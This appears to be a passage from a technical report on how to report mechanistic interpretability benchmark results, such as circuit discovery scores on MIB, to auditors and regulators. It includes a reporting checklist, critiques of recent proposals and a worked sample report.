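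Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family that can do the same task. The replication uses the same options, but with three random seeds instead of five, and Mahale fixed the criteria for success in advance. According to the study, the replication has not yet been run, and Mahale will report the result either way. Pythia-160M is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small, so even a successful replication would not show what happens in the much larger models that providers are likely to use in high-risk systems.

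## Reporting benchmark results for audits and regulators

To rely on a benchmark result, someone outside the field, such as an auditor, needs to know exactly what the researchers claim, how they tested it and how the score could mislead. They learn very little from reading only that a discovery method scored 0.03 on MIB.

Five proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover different parts of a benchmark report for auditors or regulators. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to state the assumptions behind any causal claim. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, want researchers to state exactly how they extracted and compared their circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends measuring how much a circuit changes on resampled data. Seth and colleagues' library computes six diagnostics and reports each separately.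 Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for guidelines that researchers keep revising on a shared platform.

The proposals complement each other. Lin and Liu's does not require error bars, and a paper can report careful error bars on a number that nobody can interpret. All five proposals come from researchers and are not binding, so a company would also have to follow any official evaluation guidance that applies to its system.

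The checklist below combines these proposals with problems that came up in the benchmarks.

| Item | What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model, the behaviour, and whether the claim is causal | Readers mistake a good score for an explanation |
| Answer key | Compiled, trained into the model, found by hand, or none | An apparent error may be a gap in the key |
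| Specification | Every setting, including how the software breaks ties | Another analyst gets a different circuit |
| Edge recovery | AUROC, with precision and recall at the circuit's actual size | Most edges in the circuit may be false |
| Faithfulness | Separate scores under several ablations | The better of two circuits may depend on the ablation |
| Baselines | Random circuits of the same size | Large circuits look stable whatever they contain |
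| Uncertainty | Separate intervals over prompts, seeds and tasks | A small lead may be noise |
| Failures | Runs that crashed, gave no valid score or were discarded | The remaining runs may be unusually good |
| Tuning | The data used to choose settings, and how many settings the researchers tried | The method may suit only the test set |
| Code and versions | Code, data, software versions and an identifier for the exact weights | Nobody can repeat the result |

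### The claim and its assumptions

Suppose a researcher resamples everything outside a 300-edge circuit and GPT-2 small still picks the same name on 99% of prompts. The researcher can report that directly. The claim that GPT-2 small normally finds the name through those 300 edges is stronger, and Lin and Liu argue that it needs assumptions the score does not test. For activation patching they list three:

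- Circuit completeness: the circuit includes every pathway that causes the behaviour.
- Pathway exclusivity: patching does not switch on a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- Metric sufficiency: the metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

The spurious carry variable in Llama-3.1 is an example of how the second can fail.

Lin and Liu want a paper's abstract to state whether its claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. For each core assumption, the paper should include a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it. It should also explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

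Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that this is not current practice. A single coder rated each paper on four points: what type of claim the abstract made, whether the paper disclosed its assumptions, whether it included a test that could refute the claim, and whether it used a validation score instead of stating assumptions. No paper had a section devoted to its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None had the full test Lin and Liu wanted, though three had a partial one. Five relied on a validation score as causal support, three did so in part, and two kept validation separate from causal support.

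The audit is weak evidence about the field because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and some of the ratings are debatable. For example, they record no falsifiability test for the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues, who had searched for the worst failure of completeness and reported it. Lin and Liu also say that circuit has ten heads, when it has 26.

Their larger check, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, also found no section on assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. Their agreement on disclosure was also low (kappa = 0.26). The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, because an auditor needs to know what would make a claim false.

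### Settings nobody thinks to mention

Sheng and Fu found that a rule for breaking ties could determine whether two models appeared to share a circuit. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logic proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The top ten attention heads in the two models had an average overlap of 0.666, which corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten.

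Many heads had equal scores, however, and the software broke ties by list order, which was the same for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the models, the extracted graphs or the scores, the overlap fell to about 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons.

A report should state which graph the researchers extracted, the extraction rule and threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, and the random baseline. It should also state whether each attention head's query and key share one node or have separate nodes, whether the researchers compared heads or connections, and which control experiments limit the conclusion.

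A configuration file is a safer way to report benchmark settings than a prose description, which will probably leave something out because few researchers would think of choices such as tie-breaking as decisions. The library of Seth and colleagues stores the task, model, discovery algorithm, level of detail, scores and discovery settings in one record. The report still has to identify the software version, because defaults such as the tie-breaking rule may exist only in the code.

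### Scores that keep different failures apart

When a benchmark has a known circuit, reports should include precision and recall alongside AUROC, because in a large graph a method with a high AUROC can still return mostly false edges. The precision should be for the circuit the auditor will receive, because a method may do well when it returns 1,000 edges and badly when it returns 50. For an ordinary language model without ground truth, leaving precision blank is better than calculating it from a hand-found circuit and presenting it as an error rate.

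Faithfulness needs more than one number too, since changing the ablation can reverse a ranking. Seth and colleagues separate the following diagnostics:

- Causal patching changes everything outside the circuit towards its counterfactual value.
- Ablation faithfulness removes everything outside the circuit, with several possible replacements.
- Stability measures whether discovery on another sample gives a similar circuit.
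- Robustness repeats the patching test with paraphrases, distracting sentences and other counterfactuals.
- Baseline comparison uses random circuits and circuits chosen by the size of their weights.
- Generalization applies the circuit to a related task without a new search.

They also mark some results as invalid where a formula would return a misleading number. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 0.05 on normal inputs and 0.03 on counterfactual ones, so it barely does the task. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.13 would have a faithfulness of (0.13 − 0.03) / (0.05 − 0.03), or 5, which is high only because the denominator is close to zero.

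Combined scores make such problems harder to see. The MIB leaderboard, as Mueller and colleagues describe it, has a summary column that averages results after converting each to a value between 0 and 1. The conversion turns a perfect CMD of 0 into 0.50, and the 0.75 scored by a method whose circuits do nothing into 0.68. The averages also change when a visitor filters the table by model or task. Anyone who cites the leaderboard should therefore give the original scores, the date and the filter.

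### Baselines of the same size

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Size alone can produce such an overlap. If two circuits each contain a random share $p$ of the edges, their expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

For circuits with 90% of the edges, that is 0.82, so random circuits would pass.

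When Sheng and Fu repeated an extraction on the same model, the connections in the two results had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77. The rankings agreed better than chance, but the overlap alone was little evidence of stability.

Lan and colleagues recommend null tests that go beyond random circuits, such as running the method on a random model or with scrambled labels. A method that still returns a convincing circuit in these tests has failed an important check. Passing a null test is much weaker evidence that a method works. For example, small random circuits usually do nothing, so almost any sensible method beats them. A report should also include results from an established method that takes little compute, such as plain EAP, to show what the new method adds.

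### Intervals, and what they cover

Part of the variation between circuits comes from the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's approximate scores, it often exceeded the mean. More prompts would give a better estimate of an edge's average effect, but the effect would still vary from prompt to prompt.

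The study also ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts and the same size as the original dataset. The overlap between two circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. It was 0.79 for new datasets from the same source and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Fresh prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did, which is odd because both should involve about the same amount of sampling noise. Other differences between the experiments may explain this. For example, the paraphrasing test left out the subject-verb agreement task.

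Changing the settings had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, one Greater-Than circuit had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. However, many of the circuits in that comparison did not work. Those for the indirect-object task had between 3 and 12 edges, and their output differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Circuits that fail are likely to differ from one another, so a report should give the circuits' faithfulness alongside any stability figure.

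An interval over prompts is relevant to an auditor who will use new prompts of the same kind. An interval over random seeds shows how much the result depends on randomness in the algorithm. Neither shows how much the result would vary on a new task. Estimating that requires comparing results across tasks, and most benchmarks have too few tasks for a precise estimate.

### Discarded runs and tuning

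Failed runs belong in the report because failures may not be random, as Mahale's study of regulatory statements showed. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete samples of the data and reporting negative cases. It would also help to report how many runs the researchers started, how many finished, how many had a valid score and how many they used.

Tuning can make a method look better than it is, even when nobody intends that. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings on one test set and reports the best score. If the scores vary independently by chance and follow a normal distribution, the reported score will on average be almost two standard deviations too high. MIB has a private test set for this reason, but a researcher can still choose settings on the public test set and report the score from that set. The report has to state which test set the score comes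 from and how many settings the researcher tried.

### What certified and provable circuits guarantee

Two papers from 2026 offer guarantees in addition to scores. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt with probability $p$ and run the method on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
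3. Certify a component as in if its share of the runs is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and as out if the share of runs without it is. Otherwise abstain, which leaves the component out of the circuit as undecided.

The certificate covers

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. With their usual settings for image models, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives a single edit. They report guarantees for up to 59 edits, but for that the formula requires deleting almost 99% of the data in each run.

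Their theorem states that a certified component keeps its status after these edits, with 99.9% confidence. The formula supports a weaker but useful guarantee, that an edit within the limit cannot turn a certified edge into one that most runs reject. Suppose a method always includes a certain edge unless one unusual prompt is in the data. If the original dataset lacks that prompt, the edge appears in every run and is certified. Suppose one edit then adds the prompt, and the prompt survives deletion in 40% of runs. The edge now appears in only the other 60%, which is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so it becomes undecided and drops out of the circuit.

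On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG circuits used 30%. The procedure took about 2.4 times as long as running the discovery method once. Anani and colleagues tested it on image models and GPT-2 small, and its performance on larger language models is still unknown. They also warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model, since a method that always returned the last layer would receive a perfect certificate.

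Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software to prove that a circuit's outputs differ from the full model's by no more than a chosen tolerance. One version of the proof covers every input within a small distance of given examples. Another covers every value that the removed components could take on such inputs. Circuits found by ordinary sampling passed the input test in 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the provable circuits always passed and were only slightly larger.

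The proof-based searches took between 3 and 90 minutes each on average, compared with less than a second for sampling, and were limited to small image networks. The input guarantee also suits images better than text, because a slightly altered pixel still belongs to a possible image, while a slightly altered word embedding usually corresponds to no word.

Hadad and colleagues also show why a report that calls a circuit minimal has to define the term. In one example, three components output $b$, $a$ and $a$, and the network combines them with XOR, so the two copies of $a$ cancel. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct. The three-part circuit therefore passes a test that removes one component at a time, even though the component that outputs $b$ is enough.

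### From the benchmark to the audited system

A provider might argue that its circuit is reliable because the discovery method did well on a benchmark. The argument has these premises:

1. The method did well on the benchmark's models.
2. The audited model resembles them in the ways that affect the method.
3. The audited behaviour resembles the benchmark's tasks.
4. The audit uses the settings that earned the score.
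5. The auditor can run the method on the weights in actual use.

The models in a benchmark may not be similar enough to the audited model for the results to apply to it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, and MIB's largest model has 8 billion parameters. A provider with a much larger model has little evidence that the method will work equally well on that model.

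A method's score can vary by task even on the same model. In Llama-3.1, EAP-IG-activations has a CMD of 0.00 on arithmetic and 0.37 on the ARC challenge questions. Ranking job applications differs more from both tasks than they differ from each other. It may have no single correct next word, so the logit difference may not be defined.

A provider cannot copy all of MIB's settings. MIB supplies a counterfactual for every prompt, but someone has to write one for a job application, and changing the applicant's name, degree or work experience would each lead to a different circuit. MIB also scores ten circuit sizes together, while a provider has to choose one.

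An auditor needs access to the weights, or to an interface that allows the same interventions, because patching changes activations inside the model. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers cannot check a circuit. The provider could run the auditor's code on its own computers, but the auditor would then need a way to confirm that the weights tested are the ones customers use. Later fine-tuning would make the evidence outdated.

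An auditor with full access to a model can rely less on benchmark results by measuring the circuit's faithfulness and stability directly on that model and comparing the circuit with random baselines. These tests can't show how often the method finds the edges a model really uses, so the benchmark is still needed for that. Benchmarks are therefore better evidence for choosing a method than for accepting the circuit it returns.

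### A sample report

The table applies the checklist to one result from Mueller and colleagues, the CMD of EAP-IG-inputs on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. "Missing" means their results table does not give the information with the score.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over ten sizes, the method's circuits behave much like the full model when counterfactual activations replace everything else |
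| Model's ability | The right name is the model's top prediction on 92% of public test prompts, and it always beats the other name |
| Answer key | None for GPT-2 small |
| Main scores | CMD 0.03, CPR 1.85 |
| Edge recovery | AUROC 0.71 on a separate semi-synthetic model; precision and recall missing |
| Discovery settings | Five gradient steps, counterfactual activations, edges ranked by absolute score for CMD |
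| Number of prompts used for discovery | Missing |
| Counterfactual | A third name replaces the repeated one |
| Test data | 1,000 prompts; public or private set missing |
| Faithfulness at each size | Missing |
| Faithfulness under other ablations | None; all evaluations used counterfactual activations |
| Random baseline | CMD 0.75, averaged over three seeds; spread missing |
| Intervals over prompts and seeds | Missing |
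| Discarded runs and settings tried | Missing |
| Code and versions | Public code and data; exact version missing |

MIB defines its metric using the correct answer to the counterfactual input, but the counterfactual "Bob" sentences have no single correct answer, so the metric presumably compares the two original names. If so, a faithfulness of 0 on this task means roughly no preference between the names, whereas on the multiple-choice questions it can mean a preference for the wrong answer. A report should state what a score of 0 means on each task.

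The result supports the claim that EAP-IG-inputs finds much better circuits than random selection for this model and task. It does not show that the method beats plain EAP, which has the same rounded CMD. It also does not show that the small circuits work, because CMD gives them so little weight. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that MIB has no automatic measure of completeness for ordinary language models, so the circuits may also be missing important parts. An auditor could reasonably use this result to shortlist EAP-IG-inputs, but the result provides no evidence about a provider's own system.

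### Can a checklist create false confidence?

A provider could fill in every field of a form for a circuit that explains nothing, and a busy official might take the form as proof of quality. Lin and Liu recognise a similar risk, that authors could paste in standard assumptions without thinking about them, so reviewers would have to distinguish real tests from boilerplate.

Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be "Guides, not Doctrines". In their view, a guideline should cover only the minimum that an experiment needs, and passing it should count as one consideration among many. They say nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on the shared platform and use them to revise the guidelines. Software would link each claim to its assumptions and, if an assumption turned out to be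 false, mark the claims that depended on it as doubtful.

Lan and colleagues argue for continuous review by citing two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made them hard to compare. Continuous review might have uncovered this sooner, though Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform does not yet have the active users it would need.

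The reply works better for researchers than for regulators. Researchers can keep arguing about a result, but a regulator has to judge a filing on a particular date, against requirements the provider knew in advance. A regulator could name the version of the guidelines that applies and require an update when a later finding undermines an assumption in the filing.

An auditor with limited time should probably start with the comparison to random circuits and their own rerun on new prompts, because either can produce a bad result. The field on assumptions is easier to fill with plausible but empty wording.
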